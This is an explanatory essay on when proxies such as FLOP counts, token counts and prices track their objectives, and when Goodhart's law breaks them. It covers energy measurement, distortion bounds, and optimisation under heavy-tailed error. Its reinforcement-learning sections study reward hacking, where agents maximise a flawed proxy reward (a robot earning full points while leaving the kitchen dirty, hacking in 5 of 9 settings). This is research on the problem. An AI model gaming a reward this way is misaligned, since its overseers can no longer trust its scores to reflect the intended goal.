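# Compute counts and money as proxies: when they preserve an objective and when Goodhart's law returns

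## Proxies, objectives and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of one they care about but cannot measure directly. In computing, the common proxies are counts of arithmetic operations, counts of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process and generate) and amounts of money. They stand in for the energy a computation uses, the work a task needs or the danger a model poses. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the quantity it stands for once someone uses it as a target.

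Suppose a developer has to choose between two small language models that detect duplicated code, and is told to minimise floating-point operations (FLOPs) because fewer operations should use less electricity. One model needs 0.20 billion FLOPs for a pass over its input and the other needs 2.4 billion, so the developer picks the first. That model uses 8,001 joules on the test set, while the other uses 4,423. Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026) took these measurements in *Beyond FLOPs* on a server with a single graphics card.

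Two hand-picked models are weak evidence, and they may differ in accuracy. Barba Roque and colleagues also ran a whole search twice, once minimising FLOPs and once minimising predicted energy. In each run, an evolutionary algorithm varied the hidden size, the number of attention heads and other design choices to find small, accurate models. Minimising FLOPs produced models with medians of 0.79 billion operations and 5,356 joules. Minimising predicted energy produced models with medians of 0.98 billion operations and 3,605 joules. The second set used a third less energy (the paper prints 39%, but its medians give 33%) despite performing more operations, with no significant difference in accuracy. On a second task, finding vulnerabilities in C code, FLOPs did track energy, and minimising predicted energy instead brought no gain.

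The objective, V, is the quantity the developer wants to lower, here joules. The proxy, P, is the measurable quantity used in its place, here the FLOP count. Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone searches or selects for a good proxy score. An automated search through many designs puts far more pressure on the proxy than a comparison of two finished programs does, and a proxy that works well enough for the comparison can fail in the search.

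### What FLOPs, tokens and prices measure

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second. *Accuracy is not the only Metric that matters* (2023) describes the FLOP count as a proxy for a program's running time and, through running time, for its energy use on a given machine. The count weights every operation equally, regardless of how much time or energy it takes. On one programmable chip, *nanoML for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) estimated 0.928 nanojoules for a multiplication and 0.594 for an addition. This difference does little to weaken the proxy, because neural networks do roughly as many multiplications as additions.

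A bigger problem is that a FLOP count excludes the work of fetching numbers from memory, which a processor must do before it can multiply them. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) cites a well-known estimate that reading data from memory outside the chip takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as computing on it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, or about 14 gigabytes of data, the paper calculates that it takes about 2.24 joules to read the parameters once, as the model must to generate a single token.

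A token is about four characters of text, according to DT Next's *Metric madness*, a reprinted essay on workplace AI metrics. Companies count tokens to track how much AI their staff use and to work out what it costs, as The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* explains. The energy used per token varies a great deal. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) found that processing many requests together, rather than one at a time, cut the energy per generated token by up to 87%. Energy also rose steeply with the length of the preceding text in some model designs but stayed nearly flat in another.

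A price is the amount of money a seller takes for a unit of something. It combines the costs of electricity, hardware and wages with whatever margin the market allows, which makes it the broadest of these measures and the hardest to break down into its parts. A figure in money can also be an estimate calculated from another measure. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard of token use, and Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology and business site, values the top user's 30-day total of about 281 billion tokens at more than $1.4 million. That value is the token count multiplied by a list price of $5 per million tokens. Meta has not published what it paid.

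People use such measures mostly because direct measurement is laborious. To get one energy figure per model, Barba Roque and colleagues ran each model 20 times in random order, paused between runs, reset the graphics card and took the median, and the result applies to that machine. The FLOP count depends only on the model's design, so it can be calculated before training starts and is the same on every machine. Token counts are even easier to get, since the provider's billing system already records them.

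Proxies are appealing in large part because they make things comparable. The essay in DT Next draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that metrics let people compare large numbers of different things by standardising them, but lose variety in the process. A manager can rank thousands of employees by token count in an afternoon without learning whether their work was good.

Outsiders can also check a count to some extent. Someone who knows a model's design can redo the arithmetic, and a customer can compare an invoice with their own log of tokens, but neither can measure the electricity a data centre uses for a single query. This advantage shrinks when a company keeps the design secret, because outsiders then have to estimate the operations as well as the electricity.

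### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated the law at a conference on monetary economics in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law. He claimed that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

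Goodhart had a specific failure in mind, which he describes in a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for the money supply. There are several ways to add up the money in an economy, and each country tended to choose the total, or aggregate, that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had targeted.

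Part of this may be selection. If several aggregates have similar prospects, the one with the steadiest record owes some of that steadiness to luck, which does not carry over. Goodhart claimed no deep theory behind his remark, which he calls a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

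The popular wording came two decades later, from other fields. Hoskin (1996) gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, a chapter on accounting and management. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities. According to *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's open-science glossary, the sentence originally concerned examination performance.

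Later versions of Goodhart's law are stronger than the original, which said only that regularities *tend* to collapse. Strathern's version drops that qualification and is false if read literally. In the vulnerability task above, the algorithm had minimised FLOPs, yet FLOPs were still associated with energy among the models it produced (p = 6.48 × 10⁻⁷). It is therefore more useful to ask when and how a proxy stops tracking its objective.

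### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. It distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The simplest model of **regressional** Goodhart treats the proxy as the objective plus random noise, P = V + noise. Selecting for an extreme P therefore selects partly for extreme V and partly for extreme noise. FLOPs and energy behave roughly like this. *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment* (2023) reports a strong correlation between them, in the 0.70 to 0.89 band, but also large differences in energy among networks with the same FLOP count. If, for illustration, the correlation is 0.8 and both quantities follow a bell curve, a network whose FLOP count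 is two standard deviations below average will, on average, be only 1.6 standard deviations below average in energy. Choosing it still saves energy, but less than the FLOP count suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure is subject to this effect. Its size under very strong selection depends on how common very large errors are.

**Extremal.** Here selection pushes into territory where the old relationship no longer holds. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) models the energy per output token as a sum:

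energy = fixed cost + a × operations + b × memory accesses

If a program spends 10 joules on arithmetic and 2 on everything else, halving the arithmetic saves 5 of the 12 joules, and the FLOP count seems an excellent guide to energy use. Once a developer has cut the arithmetic to half a joule, halving it again saves only a quarter of a joule out of 2.5. If the trick for doing so adds half a joule of memory traffic, total energy goes up. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, meaning that the simplified measure omits a term that was small where people first observed the relationship.

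They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. For example, a program that saves operations by looking up stored answers would cross such a boundary when its table no longer fits in the chip's memory and every lookup becomes far slower.

On modern accelerators, memory traffic increasingly dominates energy use, according to *SweetSpot* (2026). *FlashAttention* (2022) reduces this traffic when computing attention, the step in which a language model relates the tokens of a text to one another. It recomputes some intermediate results that the standard method fetches from memory. It gives the same exact answer and runs much faster, even though it uses more FLOPs. It also had the lowest total GPU energy of the attention methods that *Attentions Under the Microscope* (2025) compared in training. A developer who minimised FLOPs would therefore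 reject the better method.

**Causal.** A proxy and an objective can move together even when changing the proxy doesn't change the objective. Suppose people hold more money in bank deposits because their incomes have risen. Deposits and incomes will then rise and fall together for years, so a central bank might choose deposits as a target. But higher deposits are an effect of higher incomes, so if the bank caps deposits, incomes and prices can carry on as before. The intervention itself breaks the correlation, even if nobody cheats. In the bluntest form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the authority sets the number directly. Goodhart notes that authorities have a motive to show that they have met their own targets.

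In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. Some employees then used an in-house tool to automate unnecessary tasks and raise their counts, according to Financial Times reporting in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Amazon officially doesn't use the counts in performance reviews, but one employee said that managers look at them anyway. Huxiu reports that Amazon later shut its ranking down.

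Manheim and Garrabrant would classify this as the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. They also connect adversarial behaviour with Campbell's law, which arguably predates Goodhart's and holds that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

The developer in the opening example had no adversary. All the models in the final set for duplicate detection had a single hidden layer. In the vulnerability task, the number of layers still varied and was very clearly associated with energy. One plausible reading is that the search for duplicate detectors had removed the differences in depth, which change FLOPs and energy together, and left only differences that affect the two unequally. If so, the search itself helped to weaken FLOPs as a proxy for energy.

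### A wrong objective and a bad measurement

People often use Goodhart's law for two complaints that call for different remedies. One is that an organisation has the wrong objective, and the other is that it has a sensible objective but measures it badly. We can tell them apart by imagining a free and perfect way to measure the stated objective. If the complaint would disappear once everyone had it, the complaint is about measurement.

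The FLOP example passes this test easily. A developer with an accurate reading of joules for every candidate program would no longer make the bad choice. Objections to token leaderboards are more mixed. One is that tokens don't measure the quality of someone's work, and a perfect measure of useful work would answer it. But the essay in DT Next also asks which values are worth pursuing, and takes from Nguyen the point that what people measure shapes their goals. Even a perfect measure would not resolve these concerns.

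It helps to fix the objective V before arguing about the proxy P, because the same quantity can be either. Joules are the objective when the question is how well FLOPs stand in for them. For someone who cares about carbon emissions, joules are a proxy, and a poor one if one data centre runs on hydropower and another on coal. Someone who switches from energy to emissions partway through an argument has changed the objective, and the failure they point to is little evidence about how well FLOPs stand in for joules.

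Agreeing on the objective does not solve the measurement problem. In the opening example, everyone can agree that the aim is to use less energy, and the developer can count the operations correctly. The developer still makes the wrong choice because the count does not rank the two programs by energy use.

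## When a proxy preserves order and relative size

How accurate a proxy must be depends on the decision it is used for. If the FLOP count ranked every pair of programs correctly by energy use, the developer could find the program that uses the least energy by minimising the count, even if the differences between counts were misleading. For example, a program with a count only 1% higher than another's might use twice as much energy. That does no harm to someone who just wants the program that uses less, but it would badly mislead someone working out how many runs a battery will last.

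Measurement theory classifies scales by how we can change their numbers without losing anything they convey. For example, *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) treats inches and centimetres as equally legitimate units of length. According to Narens (1981), a ratio scale allows only multiplication by a positive constant. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, and an ordinal scale allows any strictly increasing transformation. To grade a proxy, we can treat P as a transformation of V and ask which kind it is.

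| Relation of P to V | Name | What someone can safely do with P |
|---|---|---|
| P is a strictly increasing function of V | order preservation | pick the best from any set of options with certain outcomes |
| P = aV + b, with a > 0 | interval preservation | also rank gambles by expected value |
| P = aV, with a > 0 | ratio preservation | also rank options by benefit per unit of cost, and compare totals over varying numbers of items |

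A proxy that preserves only order can favour the wrong option when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose V is a program's energy use in joules and the proxy is P = V², which preserves the order of positive values. One program always uses 5 joules. Another uses 1 joule when it finds the answer in its cache and 8 when it doesn't, each half the time, so it averages 4.5 joules and is the better choice. But its average proxy score is 32.5, compared with 25 for the first program, so a developer who minimises the average score picks the wrong one.

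Only a proxy of the form aV + b ranks every gamble in the same order as expected V. Suppose three options have different values of V. Some gamble between the lowest and the highest has the same expected V as the middle option. If its expected score differed from the middle option's score, a small shift in the odds would produce a gamble that is better than the middle option by V but worse by the proxy, or the reverse. The middle option's score must therefore divide the gap between the other two scores in the same proportion as its V divides the gap between their values of V, so the three points lie on a straight line when score is plotted against V.

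The added constant b can reverse the order of totals when the number of items varies. If a meter adds 10 joules to every reading, three calls of 2 joules each give a total reading of 36 joules, while one call of 9 joules gives 19, even though the three calls use less energy. If every job took the same number of calls, the constant would add the same amount to each total and leave their order unchanged. The constant can also reverse a ranking by benefit per joule. A program that solves 10 problems for 1 joule solves more per joule than one that solves 30 for 5 joules, but the meter readings give about 0.9 problems per joule for the first and 2 for the second.

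This can also happen outside computing. *On the Meaningfulness of Optimal Solutions to Scheduling Problems* considers jobs on a single machine, with penalties for finishing early or late. A schedule can be optimal under one way of measuring the penalties but not under another that seems equally acceptable, for instance when the penalties stand for lost goodwill or customer satisfaction. A planner may be able to rank customers by how annoyed they are, but adding up their annoyance also requires measuring how much more annoyed one customer is than another.

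### A bound on the loss

Few real proxies are exact multiples of their objective, but some stay within a fixed band around such a multiple, and these are still very useful.

Suppose V and P are positive costs, and there are positive constants α and β such that αV ≤ P ≤ βV for every available option. Someone minimises P and ends up with option x, while the option with the lowest true cost is y. Then:

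αV(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ P(y) ≤ βV(y)

The inequality in the middle holds because x has the lowest P of all the options, and the other two are just the band. Dividing by α gives V(x) ≤ (β/α)V(y), so the chosen option costs at most β/α times the true minimum. With the tightest possible band, β/α is the distortion: the largest value of P/V among the available options divided by the smallest. (Economists use the word too. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion and their risk, but his distortion is not this ratio.)

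If a proxy has a distortion of 1.5, the option with the lowest P therefore has a V at most 1.5 times the lowest achievable. This bound holds however many options the search covers, whereas with unbounded random error a wider search can turn up ever larger errors. If the search stops at an option whose P is within 10% of the lowest, the bound rises by 10%, to 1.65 times. When the goal is to maximise V, the same steps guarantee at least α/β of the highest achievable V.

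Caps work similarly. If a rule forbids options with P above B, every permitted option has αV ≤ P ≤ B, and so V ≤ B/α. This guarantee depends only on α. The constant β determines how much the rule forbids needlessly, because options with V up to B/β are certain to pass, while those with V between B/β and B/α may be permitted or forbidden.

Neither low distortion nor preserved order guarantees the other. When the objective V ranges from 1 to 100, the proxy P = V² preserves order perfectly but has a distortion of 100. A proxy that is always within 5% of V will often swap options that are close together, but minimising it gives a V at most about 11% above the lowest available, because it only swaps options with similar values of V.

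The phrase "every available option" is the weak point, because it has to include whatever the optimiser can create as well as what people have already seen. Suppose an engineer measures 1,000 existing programs and finds that P/V lies between 0.8 and 1.2. For a choice among those 1,000, the loss is at most 50%. That bound does not cover new programs written by an automated search. The search is also more likely than chance to find programs with P/V below 0.8, since of two programs with the same true cost it keeps the one with the lower P. A program that looks up stored answers instead of doing arithmetic could have a P/V of 0.01, and that program alone would raise the distortion to 120.

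Looking at what all programs consist of is more promising than measuring another thousand programs. Those too are programs that somebody has already written, so measuring them doesn't help much.

### Counting unlike operations

Suppose operation A uses 1 joule and operation B uses 10, but each counts as one operation. A job takes either 100 A's or 40 B's. A developer who minimizes the count picks the 40 B's, which use 400 joules instead of 100.

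P/V is 1 for a program made of A's and 0.1 for one made of B's, so the distortion is 10. The developer's choice uses 4 times as much energy as the 100-joule version, and the loss could have been larger. A version with 99 B's would still have had the lower count, but it would have used 990 joules. Capping the count at 50 operations doesn't solve the problem, because it allows the 400-joule version and blocks the 100-joule one. The cap does guarantee that no program uses more than 500 joules.

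The example extends to any number of operations. Let n₁, n₂ and so on be how often a program performs each operation, c₁, c₂ and so on the true costs, and w₁, w₂ and so on the weights in the proxy:

V = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …

P = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

P/V is then a weighted average of the ratios w₁/c₁, w₂/c₂, …, with each operation weighted by its share of the true total. An average can't lie outside the range of the values it averages, so the distortion over all possible programs is at most the largest ratio divided by the smallest. The engineer can therefore bound the distortion for every program, including those nobody has written yet, by measuring a finite list of operations.

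The distortion is 1 only if the weights are proportional to the energy each operation uses. If every mix of operations is available, a weighted sum needs proportional weights even to preserve order, so any sum that preserves order also preserves ratios. Suppose the engineer gives B a weight of 8 when it should be 10. Then 12 B's score 96 and use 120 joules, while 100 A's score 100 and use 100 joules, so the proxy ranks the two programs in the wrong order. The same problem arises whenever the ratio of B's weight to A's differs from the ratio of their energy use, because we can always choose a number of A's and a number of B's whose ratio lies between the two.

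With a weight of 8, the distortion is 1.25, so the loss can't exceed 25%, which would be acceptable in many settings. But an operation missing from the count has a weight of zero. If a job could consist of that operation alone, α would be zero and there would be no bound on the loss. FLOP counts leave out memory reads, so any useful bound for them needs a limit on how much data a program can move per unit of arithmetic.

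Real costs can also depend on context. For example, a read from memory on the chip costs less than a read from memory outside it. The argument still holds if the engineer uses the highest and lowest cost of each operation, but the band is wider. If a read can cost from 1 to 100 units, a proxy with a single weight for reads has a distortion of at least 100, even without other errors.

### Why a high rank correlation isn't enough

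Working out a band takes effort, so people often justify a proxy with a rank correlation instead. A common choice is Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs the proxy orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

Suppose 100 options are worth 1 to 100, where more is better, and a proxy ranks them correctly except for the worst, which it places first. Whoever picks the option with the highest proxy score gets the one worth 1. Yet the proxy misorders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so its Kendall rank correlation with the true values is (4,851 − 99)/4,950, or 0.96, which most people would consider excellent.

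If a proxy ranks the worst of n options first and orders the rest correctly, tau is 1 − 4/n. Adding options therefore raises tau without improving the choice. With 10,000 options, tau is 0.9996, but choosing by the proxy still gives the worst one. Tau can also be near zero when the choice is perfect. If a proxy ranks the best of 100 options first and orders the other 99 at random, tau averages 0.02.

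Tau averages over all pairs, but someone who maximises the proxy looks only at the top of the list. The correlation is informative for decisions that resemble this average. Someone using the proxy to choose between two options drawn at random from the original 100 goes wrong only 2% of the time. Taking the top ten by the proxy gives options worth 86.5 on average, compared with 95.5 for a perfect proxy, but taking only the top option is ruinous.

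Distortion reveals the problem. If the proxy scores the option worth 1 at 101 and every other option at its true value, P/V ranges from 1 to 101.

### Reward functions that never conflict

Reinforcement learning lets us go beyond hand-made examples and ask how often two different measures rank everything an agent might do in the same order. In this branch of machine learning, an agent receives numerical rewards for its actions in an environment. A policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A policy's value, J, is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards discounted. The true reward function defines the objective, and the one that designers write down or learn from data defines the proxy.

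Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), and unhackable otherwise. Unhackability is a weaker requirement than order preservation because it allows one function to tie two policies that the other ranks differently.

Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms. A clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, while the proxy gives 1 point for each clean room. The proxy and the true values then never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. But if a clean kitchen is worth 3, cleaning only the kitchen is better than cleaning the attic and the bedroom, yet it gets half as many proxy points.

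Even the harmless version is harmless only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the proxy can conflict with the true objective again, even with the original room values. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, and does so nine times out of ten, produces an average true value of 1.8 and an average proxy reward of 0.9. Always cleaning only the attic produces 1 of each, so the proxy ranks it higher even though it is worth less.

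Skalse and colleagues prove that such conflicts are nearly unavoidable. Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every slight change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions can avoid conflict only if one gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case for the set of all policies, which makes the result sound more restrictive than it is. Doubling every reward, for example, gives a different reward function that ranks the policies identically, so the two don't conflict.

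The reason is the same as with the joules. A policy's value is a sum over states and actions of the reward times the (discounted) number of times the agent takes that action in that state. Visit counts correspond to operation counts, and rewards correspond to weights. Around a policy in an open set, we can change the visit counts slightly in any direction the environment permits. Unless the two value functions increase in the same direction, some small change will raise one and lower the other. If they do, then J₂ = aJ₁ + b, so a proxy that preserves order here also preserves intervals.

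Ignoring policies that no sensible training process would produce doesn't solve the problem, because the set of all policies within any positive distance of the best achievable value still contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies partly works. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the deterministic policies form such a set. Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward function, there is then another that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently, but never reverses the original order of any pair. To find it, they gradually change the original reward function into an opposing one and stop when a pair of policies first ties, which must happen before any pair can swap places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem fails if all the visit counts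 lie on one straight line, because any reward function can then rank the policies only in one direction along the line, in the other direction, or all equal. Excluding this rare case repairs the theorem.

The theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists. A designer who has already written a proxy still has to check whether it is unhackable, and even then it may be of little use. A constant reward conflicts with no objective, but it is useless. If all three rooms are worth 1 and the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, there is also no conflict, yet the robot can get the maximum proxy reward while leaving the kitchen dirty.

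*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a guarantee that covers only two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the proxy. This guarantee rules out a conflict between the proxy and the objective when comparing those two, perhaps the most important comparison, but it doesn't cover a third policy that the agent might pass through during training.

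That nearly all proxies are hackable is less worrying than it sounds, because a hackable pair need not lead to any hacking. The definition also counts behaviour with high true value and low proxy reward, and an agent that optimises the proxy is unlikely to come across much of it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest counting a conflict only if the true values differ by more than some tolerance. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. That is too many to dismiss the theorem as a technicality, though Pan and colleagues constructed the proxies for the purpose.

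*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out a tolerance of this kind for a neighbouring problem, in which the reward is right but the agent plans with a faulty model of its environment. With no tolerance, the same impossibility holds on any set of policies that contains an open set. With one, there is a guarantee. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, let h be the effective planning horizon in steps, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state (measured by total variation distance). Then no two policies can conflict by more than

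h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

under both the true environment and the model. For δ = 0.001 and a horizon of 10 steps, this is about 0.09 out of a maximum total reward of 10. For a horizon of 100 steps it is about 9 out of 100. The same model error therefore matters ten times as much, relative to what is at stake, when the agent plans ten times as far ahead.

### How far apart two reward functions are

For errors in the reward function itself, we would also like a number rather than a yes or no. The sum of squared differences between two reward functions' entries is a poor choice because it doesn't reflect how they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 puts it far from the original by this measure, although both rank every policy identically. If we multiply a reward function by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number, the two results are almost the same by this measure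 but rank policies in opposite orders.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes such irrelevant differences before measuring distance. The name stands for standardised reward comparison, a family of distances computed in three steps.

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward function by a standard representative of all those that differ from it only in two harmless ways. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run these payments cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state and not on the policy. The other harmless change moves reward around among the states an action may lead to, while keeping the action's average reward the same.
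2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, so that doubling all the rewards makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised functions.

The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Potential shaping can add a constant to every policy's value, so a distance of zero guarantees only interval preservation. Two reward functions at distance zero can still differ on which of two policies gives more value per dollar.

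What makes a small distance useful is a bound on the loss. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that the proxy rates at least as highly. The true value lost is at most

U × (best true value − worst true value) × distance

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on which two reward functions we compare. Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction: for any two reward functions, some switch of this kind loses at least a fixed fraction of the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

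STARC's guarantee is weaker than the distortion bound in one respect, because it limits the loss to a share of the range between the best and the worst policy, and that range can be very large. If policies use between 1 and 1,000 joules, a loss of 1% of the range is about 10 joules, so the chosen policy uses about eleven times as much energy as the best one. A distortion of 1.01 would limit the extra energy to 0.01 joules. But STARC also works for rewards that can be negative, where the ratio P/V has no useful meaning.

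Skalse and colleagues tested STARC distances on small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions. For each pair, they compared the distance between the two reward functions with the loss from optimising one when the other is the true one. The correlation was 0.856 for a STARC distance, against 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. A different norm raised the STARC figure to 0.873. This is an improvement, but random environments may not resemble the ones people care about, and a high correlation across all pairs can hide individual pairs where the distance predicts the loss poorly.

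In a second test, on a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward function that differed from the true one only by potential shaping, although the correct distance is zero. It was 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, and two intermediate cases fell in between, in the expected order. The estimates could rank candidate rewards, but they would make the bound on the loss far too loose to rely on. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions.

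STARC also depends on how the environment responds to actions, which EPIC by design does not. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, because a developer can estimate the distance by sampling from whichever environment the agent will face. But the developer has to know which environment that is, since two reward functions that agree perfectly in one may conflict in another. The calculation also requires the true reward function, so a designer who has only the proxy can't compute the distance. It suits experiments in which researchers choose the true reward and check how closely a learning method recovers it.

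## How proxy error behaves under stronger optimisation

A distortion bound holds however hard someone searches, but using one requires knowing the largest possible error. Often a developer knows only roughly how the errors are spread, for example that most are within 10% and a few are much larger. Those few may hardly affect the proxy's correlation with the objective, but they can still determine what a strong search finds, because selecting for high scores also favours large errors. In what follows, a higher V is better unless V is a cost.

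### Normal error

Suppose P = V + error, where V and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. If they also have the same variance, an option that scores 4 has an expected V of 2, because V and the error contribute equally to the score on average.

If V has variance 3 and the error has variance 1, we can treat V as the sum of three independent normal pieces with variance 1 and the error as a fourth. The four pieces are interchangeable, so each contributes a quarter of the score on average, and V contributes three quarters. In general:

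expected V = P × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error))

This fraction is also the square of the correlation between P and V, so with a correlation of 0.9, about 81% of a high score reflects V.

Now suppose a developer draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest P. If V and the error each have a standard deviation of 1, the averages are:

| Options drawn | P of the winner | V of the winner | V of the winner with a perfect proxy |
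|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

In every row, half of the winner's score is error, but the winner's V keeps rising. V rises slowly with either this proxy or a perfect one, roughly in proportion to the square root of log n for large n. The imperfect proxy always produces 71% of the gain in V that a perfect one would. The developer can make up the difference by drawing more options, since about 3,000 draws with this proxy do as well as 100 with a perfect one.

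This seems to contradict Strathern's version of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how both can be true. It proves that when V and the error are independent and normal, the correlation between P and V among options that pass a threshold falls to zero as the threshold rises. Nearly all the options that pass a very high threshold lie just above it, so their scores hardly differ, while their true values still vary a good deal. The score no longer helps anyone choose among these options, even though they are still far better than the rest.

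A proxy with a higher overall correlation to the objective stays informative under stricter selection. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 stays informative until selection is stricter than about one in 50 billion. With a correlation of 0.9, it stays informative only until selection is stricter than the top 12%.

### Light and heavy tails

The normal model is reassuring because very large errors are rare in it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that among values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are more than five above. If V and the error are both standard normal and add up to 10, the probability density for a split of 5 and 5 is therefore about 70 billion times that for a split of 10 and 0. High scores usually come from options with both a high V and a positive error.

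Heavy-tailed distributions reverse this because extreme values are much more common. Suppose V and the error are each at least 1, with a probability density proportional to 1/x⁴. A score of 10 is then about 60 times as likely to split into 9 and 1 as into 5 and 5. High scores come from options with one extreme part and one ordinary part, and if the error has the heavier tail, the extreme part is nearly always the error.

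The exponential distribution is the borderline case. With density e⁻ˣ for both parts, every split of 10 has the same density, e⁻¹⁰.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* states a theorem for independent V and error. If the error is heavy-tailed (specifically, subexponential) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average V of the options above a proxy threshold returns to the average V of all options as the threshold rises, because options then pass it through large errors rather than high V. If the error's upper tail is lighter than an exponential and V has no maximum, the average V of the options above the threshold rises without limit.

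El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases in detail, also assuming independence. In two of them V is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

With an exponential error that averages 0.1, stricter selection raises the average V until the developer keeps only the top 10% of options by proxy score, whose V averages 0.90. Beyond that point the average stops rising. Each further increase of 0.1 in the threshold cuts the chance of passing by the same factor for every value of V, so the mix of options that pass stays the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.

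With a power-law error, harder selection lowers V. Suppose the error is always at least 0.05 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.05/x)^2.5. Over all options, this proxy has a correlation of 0.97 with V, which most people would be happy with. The results of selecting by it are:

| Options kept | Average V |
|---|---|
| all | 0.50 |
| top 26% | 0.86 |
| top 6% | 0.94 |
| top 3.3% | 0.93 |
| top 1 in 4,000 | 0.64 |
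| top 1 in 500,000 | 0.52 |

To score 10, an option needs an error of at least 9 if V is 1 and at least 10 if V is 0. Under a power law, an error of at least 10 is nearly as likely as one of at least 9, so a high V is hardly an advantage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. Their suggested rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation. For this proxy, that would mean stopping at the top 26%, well before the actual peak at about 6%, so the rule is at best a rough guide.

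They also show that heavy tails are harmless when the objective V has a heavier tail than the error. If both follow power laws, the correlation among the top options then tends to 1, because a few options are so good that no plausible error can match them.

Selecting for a high P can give a lower average V than choosing at random only if V and the error are related. If they are independent, an option with true value V passes the threshold t when its error exceeds t − V. This is easier when V is higher, so the selection favours high V, if only very slightly. "Catastrophic" in the post's title means that the effort is wasted, and the harm in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form is relative to a milder selection.

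### When the error depends on the objective

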